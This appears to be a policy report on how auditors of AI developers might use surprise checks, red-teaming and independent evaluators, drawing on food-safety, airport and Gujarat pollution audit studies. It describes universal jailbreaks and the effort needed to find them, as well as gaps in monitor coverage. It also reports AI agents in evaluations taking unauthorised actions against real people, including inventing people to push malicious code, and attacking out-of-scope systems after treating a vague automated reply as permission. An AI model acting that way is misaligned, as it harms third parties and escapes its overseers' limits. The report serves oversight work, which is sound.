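The trial also doesn't rule out a fairly large effect. Its margin of error runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer problems with surprise inspections to 2.5 points more. Against a base of 3.5%, an extra 2.5 points would be an increase of about 70%. So the result is hard to reconcile with a doubling like Maricopa's, but it's compatible with the Las Vegas figures.

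Dutch inspectors had a similar experience in nursing homes, which they visited first without warning and later by appointment. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reports that the surprise visits revealed no additional or different risks. They gave a better view of the care residents received, while announced visits were better for assessing how the homes were organised. *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, an Australian literature review, found too little research to say which approach works better for accrediting health services.

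Inspectors in Minneapolis tried using announced visits to teach restaurant managers about food safety. They booked a visit, interviewed the manager at length, and then walked through the kitchen. Reske, Jenkins and colleagues (2007), in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, studied 1,314 inspections from before and after the change. The share of restaurants cited at surprise visits because the manager knew too little about preventing food poisoning fell from 43% before the booked visit to 30% after it. Citations for letting raw food contaminate other food fell from 20% to 9%. Neither problem became significantly less common in restaurants that had no booked visit.

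This is decent evidence that a scheduled visit can do lasting good, though it isn't conclusive because inspectors had some freedom over which restaurants to book. Complaints about the booked restaurants also rose, from 26 to 39 per 1,000 months of operation. Reske and colleagues suggest that managers may have become more willing to report illness, and that larger restaurants attract more complaints. Restaurant size is a poor explanation for a rise within the booked group, though it might explain why that group had more complaints than the others.

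Inspectors found fewer problems at the booked visits, typically citing two critical violations, compared with four at the earlier surprise visits. Reske and colleagues attribute this to the emphasis on teaching, though managers preparing for the visits would produce the same pattern. The city kept its surprise inspections, and these provided the evidence that the teaching had worked.

Theory gives another reason for caution. In the numerical example, surprise changes the company's decision only if the saving from a violation lies between 7.5 and 16. With or without notice, a company that would save 5 complies and one that would save 20 violates. *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019) models competing firms and finds that whether surprise produces more compliance depends on the number of firms, the demand for their product and the cost of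 complying. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so results from thousands of restaurants may not fully apply to them.

### What surprise could mean at an AI developer

The restaurant studies suggest that unannounced audits matter most for safeguard failures that can be fixed quickly. Staff could switch on a monitor that was off, or put an extra person on the alert desk, in an afternoon, so an auditor who gives a week's notice would probably never see those gaps. A classifier that fails to recognise some dangerous requests may need weeks of retraining, so hiding the audit date matters less than hiding the test questions. A developer that sees the questions beforehand can block those particular ones and leave the weakness in place.

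One form of surprise is already in use. Outside researchers test public chatbots from ordinary accounts, and the developer needn't know when they will do it or what they will ask. But such tests reach only products that customers can use, so they would have missed the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. (The model may also recognise that it's taking a test, which is a separate problem.)

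An unscheduled check of the live configuration would cover more. The auditor would pick a random time and ask to see which products send their traffic through the classifier, which version is running, and which training and evaluation runs have a monitor. This appears to be only a proposal so far. An auditor who checked on 8 July 2026 could have learned, before the attack on Hugging Face began, that the ExploitGym runs had no chain-of-thought monitor. With a week's warning, OpenAI could have switched the monitors on for the visit or moved the test to another week.

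The auditor would have needed some luck with the date, because OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 20 July, only 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Four visits a year, on random days, would have given the auditor about a 23% chance of visiting at least once in that period. Monthly visits would have given about a 54% chance.

Requests for logs avoid much of this problem because they cover past runs. An auditor in August could pick ten random days since May and ask for a list of every run on those days and a separate list of every run with a monitor. Any run that appears only on the first list had no monitor, and nobody can add one afterward. OpenAI found the Medicare case in old records, so useful evidence does survive. But random requests at short notice seem to be untried, and they would work only if the developer keeps complete records and can't edit them.

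An auditor could also interview several on-call staff separately, at short notice, and ask who has the power to stop a run and what they would do about an unexplained alert at night. If the answers differ, the written procedure isn't working. Advance notice may matter less for interviews than for checks of settings. In Minneapolis, food inspectors faulted managers' knowledge in 46% of booked visits, about as often as in earlier surprise visits, though the booked visits included more questions. It is easier for a manager to cool a fridge before an inspection than to learn food safety. Staff can still rehearse a short answer, so the auditor should ask about cases that the procedure doesn't mention.

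Auditors also need to stop word from spreading once an audit begins. For Las Vegas, Makofske suggested sending several inspectors to a large site together. An audit team could request the settings of every product at the same time, before the first product team can warn the others.

Embedded evaluators might make some unannounced inspections unnecessary. Dechenaux and Samuel note that American officials monitor meat-packing plants continuously but visit other food plants only occasionally. An evaluator who works inside a developer every day is more like the meat inspector, and sees the company when it isn't expecting an inspection. But OpenAI's four outside groups have set assignments, and an evaluator who must ask for each record gives the developer notice with every request. Evaluators and staff who work together for a long time may also become reluctant to criticise each other, which is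 one argument for rotating inspectors.

### Security and disruption

Developers have good reasons to dislike unannounced requests for sensitive information from strangers, since an attacker might make the same requests. Developers hold valuable models and private customer conversations, and a list of which systems lack monitors would help an attacker. A permanent account for an auditor would also add a credential that an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent could steal.

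Most of these risks concern who the auditors are and how they get access, which both sides can settle in advance. The developer can vet a small group of auditors, agree with them on the kinds of records they may see, and have its own staff run each query while an auditor watches. The auditors can still keep the date and the choice of system secret. If some information is too sensitive to leave the building, they can read it on site.

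A compromise would be to give 24 hours' notice, the usual limit for American workplace inspections when notice is allowed. That would probably do little harm to an interview or a request for old logs, but it would make a check of live settings unreliable, because staff can change them in minutes. In Las Vegas, restaurants did better on inspections even when they had only as long to prepare as the inspector took to finish elsewhere in the building.

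Disruption looks like a weaker objection. Ehlers and colleagues found no sign that surprise visits were more inconvenient for Danish hospitals than announced ones, and Klerks and colleagues found evidence that surprise visits reduced the burden of regulation in Dutch nursing homes. Both results make sense if much of the work of an inspection is preparing for it. Hospital visits are a rough guide to inspections of AI companies, but reading a setting or copying a log shouldn't require anyone to stop a training run.

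Tests from ordinary accounts could cause more trouble. A realistic request for help with a weapon might set off a real investigation, and the developer might call the police. Organisers of covert airport tests have to manage the same risk. A few people outside the teams under test would need a list of the test accounts and the authority to call off the response. Anyone with the list could warn the teams, so few people should have it, and the auditor should record who has seen it.

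## What does adversarial testing find that document review does not?

An auditor who arrives unannounced may catch a classifier that isn't running, but would miss one that runs all day and still lets determined people through. To find that failure, the auditor has to try to get past the classifier as those people would, which is called adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The results can be very different from what the paperwork would lead a reader to expect. The best-known example comes from American airports.

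### What happened at the airports

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, and that screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had written procedures, trained officers and modern scanners, all of which a document reviewer would have found in place.

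The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress later that year that his office had tested eight airports, with consistent results. He blamed a mixture of technology, procedures and human error. The testers were auditors from his office with no special training, which suggests that an attacker would not have needed exceptional skill to get through.

The secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, replied that numbers like these never look good out of context. He also reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered retraining, new tests of the scanners and more covert tests. He had a point about context, because the tests measured how screeners did against people who were trying to beat them, and most travellers who bring a gun to a checkpoint have forgotten about it. The TSA found more than 2,000 guns in carry-on bags in 2014, but it could have found that many even if screeners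 missed nearly everyone who hid a weapon on purpose. Similarly, a long log of blocked requests doesn't show what a classifier let through.

In November 2017, ABC News reported on a new round of tests. The government kept the results secret, but someone familiar with them indicated that screeners had failed about 80% of the time. If so, screeners went from catching about one test item in 23 to about one in five after two years of repairs. Outsiders can't tell how much of that change was real, because the new tests may have been easier or harder than the old ones.

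### One classifier, three methods

In the opening example, a developer claims that its biology classifier blocks at least 95% of requests in a written list of dangerous categories. An auditor could read about the classifier, run a fixed set of test requests through it, or attack it.

| Method | What the auditor uses | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Policies, design documents, logs and the developer's own test reports | Whether the developer planned for the danger and whether its argument makes sense | Faults in the running system, and requests that nobody tried |
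| Fixed test set | The same list of dangerous and harmless requests every time | What share of the list the classifier blocks, and whether a new version does better | Dangers missing from the list, and people who change their approach after a refusal |
| Adversarial testing | Skilled people or attacking programs, with a budget of time | That the classifier can fail, roughly what it costs to make it fail, and how bad the result is | Weaknesses the team didn't find, and how often ordinary users meet the ones it did |

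Fixed test sets are easy to repeat, and they measure false alarms as well as misses. Outsiders can also rerun the developer's set. The Frontier Model Forum notes that doing so often reveals mistakes in the original testing or a model's surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording.

But the score depends heavily on who wrote the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology requests in OpenAI's own test set. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, used a different set and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio got the lower figure even though it tested Astra with extra safeguards and OpenAI tested the model alone. The two organisations probably disagree about which requests deserve a refusal. Whether a developer met a promised 95% could therefore depend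 on the test set.

SecureBio also found that Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who tested only attacks would have missed this drop.

A fixed set of requests can also overstate a new model's improvement over older ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak requests, which try to get a model past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built the set with attacking programs told to beat earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores, so some of the gap may come from how it chose the requests. The 91.5% is more credible as a figure for Astra itself because OpenAI wrote half the set with an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training.

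Real attackers can also try again. If a model has a 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 41% chance of refusing ten in a row and about a 1% chance of refusing fifty. In practice, attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and a robust model may refuse every variation of the same trick. OpenAI runs a separate test with attackers that adjust as they go, which a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the allowed attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than its predecessors.

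Attackers also combine weaknesses that look harmless one at a time. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then got past those protections by adding a different type of attack. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A reviewer who read about each flaw separately could easily have marked both as minor.

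Red teams have blind spots too, and one that skips the design documents may never attack the older product that has no classifier.

### A safeguard test, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a procedure for this kind of test in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025). Under its five principles, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, judges whether the evidence is good enough, and plans when to reassess. AISI wrote the principles partly because clear problem statements tend to speed up progress in machine learning, as it argues in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The examples below apply the procedure to the biology classifier.

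Even the 95% claim doesn't specify the attacker, and a better requirement would. For example, a person with a biology degree and no experience attacking AI systems should be unable to get working instructions in any listed category within 100 hours. (The numbers are invented.) A red team can then show that the system fails this requirement by getting such instructions in 60 hours.

An auditor should list all the safeguards, because the classifier is seldom the only one. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse, runs a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and passes those to a slower model that decides whether to block the reply. It also restricts or bans accounts. The order matters to a tester because the slower model can only judge messages that the classifier passes to it. The list should also include which products each safeguard covers. For example, OpenAI discloses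 that its new monitor for misaligned behaviour (the model acting outside its instructions) does not cover Astra in one of its interfaces for software developers, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. That may be a good reason, but an auditor would still want to know about the exception before choosing what to attack.

The fixed sets and the red team supply the evidence. The team should attack the configuration that customers use, and record how many people worked on it, how skilled they were, what access they had and how long each success took. It also needs a way to grade severity. OpenAI asks its outside testers to check whether an attack gets answers that its policies forbid, and then whether the model is still competent during the attack, since some jailbreaks degrade a model so much that its forbidden answers are useless. For biology, a specialist would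 have to read the answers and judge whether they would help anyone.

Someone has to decide whether 60 hours of attacker effort, or 600, is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has to connect the attacker's effort to the harm. A safeguard that takes an attacker ten hours to bypass offers little protection if the model then saves six months of work, but much more if it saves only an afternoon.

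Testers should run another round when the model or its filters change, when a new attack is published, or on a set date if none of these happens. They should also check repairs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers a test in which AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem, although a reader of OpenAI's change log would have seen a completed repair.

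### How much effort does it take to defeat a deployed safeguard?

AISI has found what it calls universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. In December 2025, it compared two leading models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

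Several hours is a real improvement, but it is still only about one working day for an expert, and it is the best case. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes the gain to deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to more capable models. Robustness also varied a lot with the subject, the company and the type of access. For one model, the testers needed about five hours to defeat the safeguards on a narrow category of biology requests. An auditor who reported that number as the strength of the safeguards as a whole would mislead anyone concerned about fraud or hacking.

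Hours of expert time may also become a worse measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, finding a jailbreak depends mostly on computing power and much less on the number of skilled people. A jailbreak can also be much easier to use than to find, since one person may spend a week finding it and then post it online, where others can copy it in a minute.

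Four private red-teaming firms attacked the safeguards of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release in September 2026. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary customers can't. OpenAI reports that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and the company says it then added mitigations.

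OpenAI's searchers had large advantages over the outside firms. They could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 AI chip, not counting the computing power the attackers themselves used. OpenAI may also have counted a discovery that would not have met the criteria it gave the firms. Still, a customer who read only "four independent firms found nothing" would have overestimated the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, which is the figure a reader most needs.

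### What public bounties have found

Some developers pay outsiders to break their safeguards. The most informative results come from Anthropic and concern a classifier much like the one in the example.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited attackers to break an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable in a product.

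The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic put this version online for a week and invited the public to try eight questions of increasing difficulty. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

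A classifier that scored above 95% on a fixed test set failed within a week against a few hundred people. The score is good evidence that the classifier would stop casual misuse, but the public test showed that it would not stop everyone. The four successes took an average of more than 900 hours each if all 3,700 hours are counted, but people who failed spent most of those hours, so the successful attackers may have been much quicker.

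OpenAI ran a similar programme for biology in 2026. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get answers to five biology safety questions with a single universal prompt, from a fresh conversation and without triggering the moderation system. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, and applicants needed relevant experience. No results appear to be public.

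The bounty programme's terms limit what its results could show. It covered GPT-5.5 in one desktop product and excluded the ChatGPT website, so a lack of reported jailbreaks would tell us little about the website. The main prize was for universal jailbreaks, with smaller awards for partial ones. Favouring universal jailbreaks is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but someone planning an attack may need an answer to only one question. A person who finds a valuable jailbreak can also keep it secret, so an unclaimed bounty may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the reward is too small.

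### Two tests with the classifiers switched off

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in two of its most widely reported tests of 2026. These tests show what the models did without that protection, though it is easy to mistake them for tests of safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in July in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting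 harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

That makes nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These are not stable rates for either model, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents picked up accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agents wrongly believed they could not solve it within the rules. In other runs, the agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed.

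The incident did test AISI's own safeguards. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which compares well with OpenAI's response to its June warning. But AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

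The people those agents contacted had not agreed to take part in a test. An airport screener who misses a tester's fake bomb comes to no harm, but a less careful volunteer in this case might have approved real malicious code. It's hard to see how any finding could justify running the same test on purpose. AISI has since said that evaluators must actively justify internet access.

AISI ran its follow-up in a simulation, where the agents could attack realistic software projects and developers without touching any live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly that only the listed local systems were in scope.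 AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently once it suspects it is in a simulation.

OpenAI got the opposite ranking from its own test. Again with cyber safeguards off, it planted decoy targets around very difficult hacking problems and counted how often each model attacked the decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra respects limits better.

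One possible explanation is that the two models go wrong in different ways. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. The older models never asked. A model that has learned to leave decoys alone might still accept a weak excuse from something that looks like a supervisor. AISI also tested Astra before its public release, so the versions may have differed. OpenAI warns that its result of zero covers only two planted services in an unusual setting, but an auditor who had read only OpenAI's document would have had no reason to suspect AISI's result.

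Neither test shows what would happen if a customer tried the same thing, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this activity. To measure those safeguards, AISI would have to rerun the simulation with the classifiers on and report how many of the 29.2% got through. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, but AISI had disabled the safeguards there too, and nobody was actively defending the network.

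For work inside an AI developer, though, these tests are closer to real conditions than they may seem, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. When researchers remove the classifiers, safety depends largely on the model's own restraint, so that restraint is worth testing.

### How much does a red team's verdict depend on the team?

A jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed no matter who finds it, so the testers' skill matters much less when they find one than when they find nothing. When a team finds nothing, the reader needs to know who was looking, for how long and with what access. Estimating an upper limit on the failure rate from failed attempts is a separate statistical problem. The four firms that tested Astra are experienced, but OpenAI's own searches showed that someone with more computing power and a better view of the system could still find something.

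AISI concluded in a case study of monitors, published in November 2026, that the way a tester selects attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. A developer that designs both the safeguard and the attacks could cause this problem without meaning to. Using two testing teams with different habits would partly address it, and the auditor could learn about both teams by comparing what they find and how long they take.

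Developers sometimes object that any system will break if someone tries hard enough. AISI's record supports this, and OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. If so, reporting that a red team "broke the safeguard" adds almost no information. The useful results are how much effort the break took, what the attacker gained from it, and whether the developer noticed.

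Account bans deserve more testing than they get. OpenAI argues that one dangerous reply about biology is a limited problem, because an attacker would need help repeatedly and its account bans would get in the way. This may be right, and an auditor could test it by using a known jailbreak from an ordinary account for several weeks, asking the follow-up questions that a struggling novice would ask, and recording when the developer steps in. A ban on the second day would make the jailbreak matter much less, but if no ban comes, OpenAI's argument fails, however long the jailbreak took to find.

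Repairing one flaw is little evidence that a safeguard will withstand new attacks. OpenAI retested Astra against old jailbreaks and found no significant relapse, but its searches for new ones succeeded. The TSA retrained its officers, and most of the test weapons apparently still got through two years later. An auditor can check whether a repair had a broader effect by measuring how long the same team takes to find another flaw. If a team needs seven hours to find its first jailbreak and six to find another after the developer fixes the first, the repair fixed only that one flaw. If the next one takes 60 hours, the developer has probably strengthened the safeguard more broadly, though the team may also have used up its best ideas, so a fresh team would be a fairer test.

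## Who pays, chooses and edits the auditor, and does it change the findings?

A tester can find a serious safeguard failure and still leave it out of the report, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts. The temptation is strongest when the company under test chooses the tester, pays them and reads the draft, as is usual in private auditing. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on polluting factories in India.

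### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules are strict. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

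Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, picked at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The plants didn't know when these backchecks would happen. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if they were more accurate.

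The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers backchecked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. The approximate percentages below follow from their regression estimates.

| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay, backchecks |
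|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The false reports clustered just under the limit. For particles in chimney gas, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. A plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one that looks very clean, and it costs less to invent a reading than to take one.

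These figures allow a rough version of the calculation in the opening section, this time with real data. Assume that every violation the auditors reported was genuine. The auditors whom the plants hired then reported about 35% of the violations present, and the assigned auditors reported about 86%. A reading that an auditor had passed was over the limit about a third of the time under the old system, and about 8% of the time under the new one. (Pollution can change between an audit and its backcheck, so some of the remaining gap may be innocent.)

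Better auditors signing up for the new system doesn't seem to explain the result. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants to which the firm had been assigned. A similar comparison of the gap between audits and backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

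Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for violations far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

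Duflo and colleagues can't say which change caused the improvement, because they introduced the lottery, the central pay and the backchecks together and had too few plants to test each separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous fee and no backchecks could still take a bribe. Backchecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants could still choose whom to rehire. And a lottery would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

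There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors who had recently been through a backcheck became more accurate at plants outside the system. But neither comparison was randomised, and neither isolates the effect of who pays, so the Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that pooled funding works.

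### Do new inspectors see more, or forgive less?

Florida's restaurants neither choose nor pay their inspectors, who work for the state and arrive unannounced. Even so, inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than returning inspectors did. These figures come from *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014), which covers 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants.

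Inspectors may grow lenient as they get to know the owners, but Jin and Lee think bribery is an unlikely cause. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so a restaurant had little to gain from a bribe. An owner willing to pay one would also have had a reason to do so on the first visit. The gap remained after Jin and Lee accounted for the possibility that the agency sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants.

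Jin and Lee favour two other explanations. Inspectors care about different things, and a restaurant that expects the same person to return will fix what that person noticed last time. A new inspector finds the areas it neglected. Inspectors also seem to pay more attention on a first visit, when they don't yet know where the problems are. After adjusting for inspectors' different standards, Jin and Lee estimate that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, and they attribute this mostly to the closer attention.

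The timing fits their account, because most of the drop came on an inspector's second visit, with little change after that. A slowly growing friendship would have produced a more gradual decline. But their case against leniency as an explanation is mainly about money. An inspector may also go easy on someone they've met to avoid embarrassing them, and that would be hard to distinguish from looking less carefully. The better explanation is that returning inspectors notice less, though some leniency could also contribute.

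Both explanations give AI developers a reason to bring in new people. A company that works with the same red team every year will learn the team's favourite attacks and can prepare specifically for those. If most of the loss comes at the second visit, replacing the team every few years would be too slow. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and it didn't stop false reporting. But an AI company's computer systems are much harder to learn than a kitchen, and a completely new team would spend much of its time learning them. Adding one or two newcomers each round would keep the team's experience and still bring in people who haven't decided where to look.

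### What the developers promised in September 2026

Unlike with Gujarat's auditors, there is no evidence that any of the outside groups that examine AI models invents results. Some also refuse the developers' money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If developers' influence distorts an AI audit, it is more likely to do so through a narrow scope, a missing interview or a softened sentence than through invented results.

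Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to limit that influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 12 September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported the following month.

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include red-teaming models and testing safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) focuses on this tension. The deal isn't exclusive, and according to ITPro's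 *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will add other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
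- Each company should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms. Companies may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only for a limited time.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
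- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The condition about other business could be awkward for Accenture, which helps companies and governments use AI. Outsiders would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models. The condition about payment may also be too weak. It bans fees that depend on the findings, but an evaluator on a flat fee can still hope for a renewal. In Gujarat, the hope of being rehired was one incentive for auditors to be lenient.

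### The dispute over publication

On 5 October, three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

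Anthropic's distinction is understandable, but it gives the company the most control over the evaluators the public knows least about. It also gives a new firm a reason to make its first few reports agreeable to Anthropic.

Earlier contracts had given OpenAI a good deal of control. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research then spent three weeks that summer examining OpenAI's internal monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material, though they expected more openness in future.

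The November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were better in this respect, at least for Apollo. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

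The table compares the main arrangements. "Unclear" means that the published terms and press reports leave the point open.

| Arrangement (2026) | Selects the evaluator | Pays | Sets the scope | Chooses interviewees | May redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, summer monitoring pilot | OpenAI | Unclear for Redwood; METR says it takes no company money | Both sides, for one monitoring system | OpenAI gave access to some technical staff | OpenAI; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
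| Anthropic with Faculty, September | Anthropic | Anthropic | Details unsettled at the announcement | Unsettled; Anthropic promised direct conversations with staff | Probably Anthropic, which reserves approval over new firms' reports |
| Anthropic with evaluators it already knew, October talks | Anthropic | METR planned to use its own funding | Evaluators control methods and criteria, according to Anthropic | Unclear | Evaluators decide what to publish, according to Anthropic |
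| OpenAI with Apollo, November | OpenAI | Unclear | Both sides, around four claims | OpenAI pre-approves staff; Apollo can ask for others | OpenAI, for confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| OpenAI with METR, November | OpenAI | METR says it takes no company money | Both sides; narrower than METR proposed | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| OpenAI with Transluce, November | OpenAI | Unclear | Both sides, for one group of internal tests | OpenAI pre-approves staff | OpenAI; no public results on internal-only models |
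| OpenAI with Goodfire, November | OpenAI | Unclear | Both sides; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information |

In every case, the developer selected the evaluator and could decline to invite it back. METR doesn't take a fee, but it could lose the access it needs to do this work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

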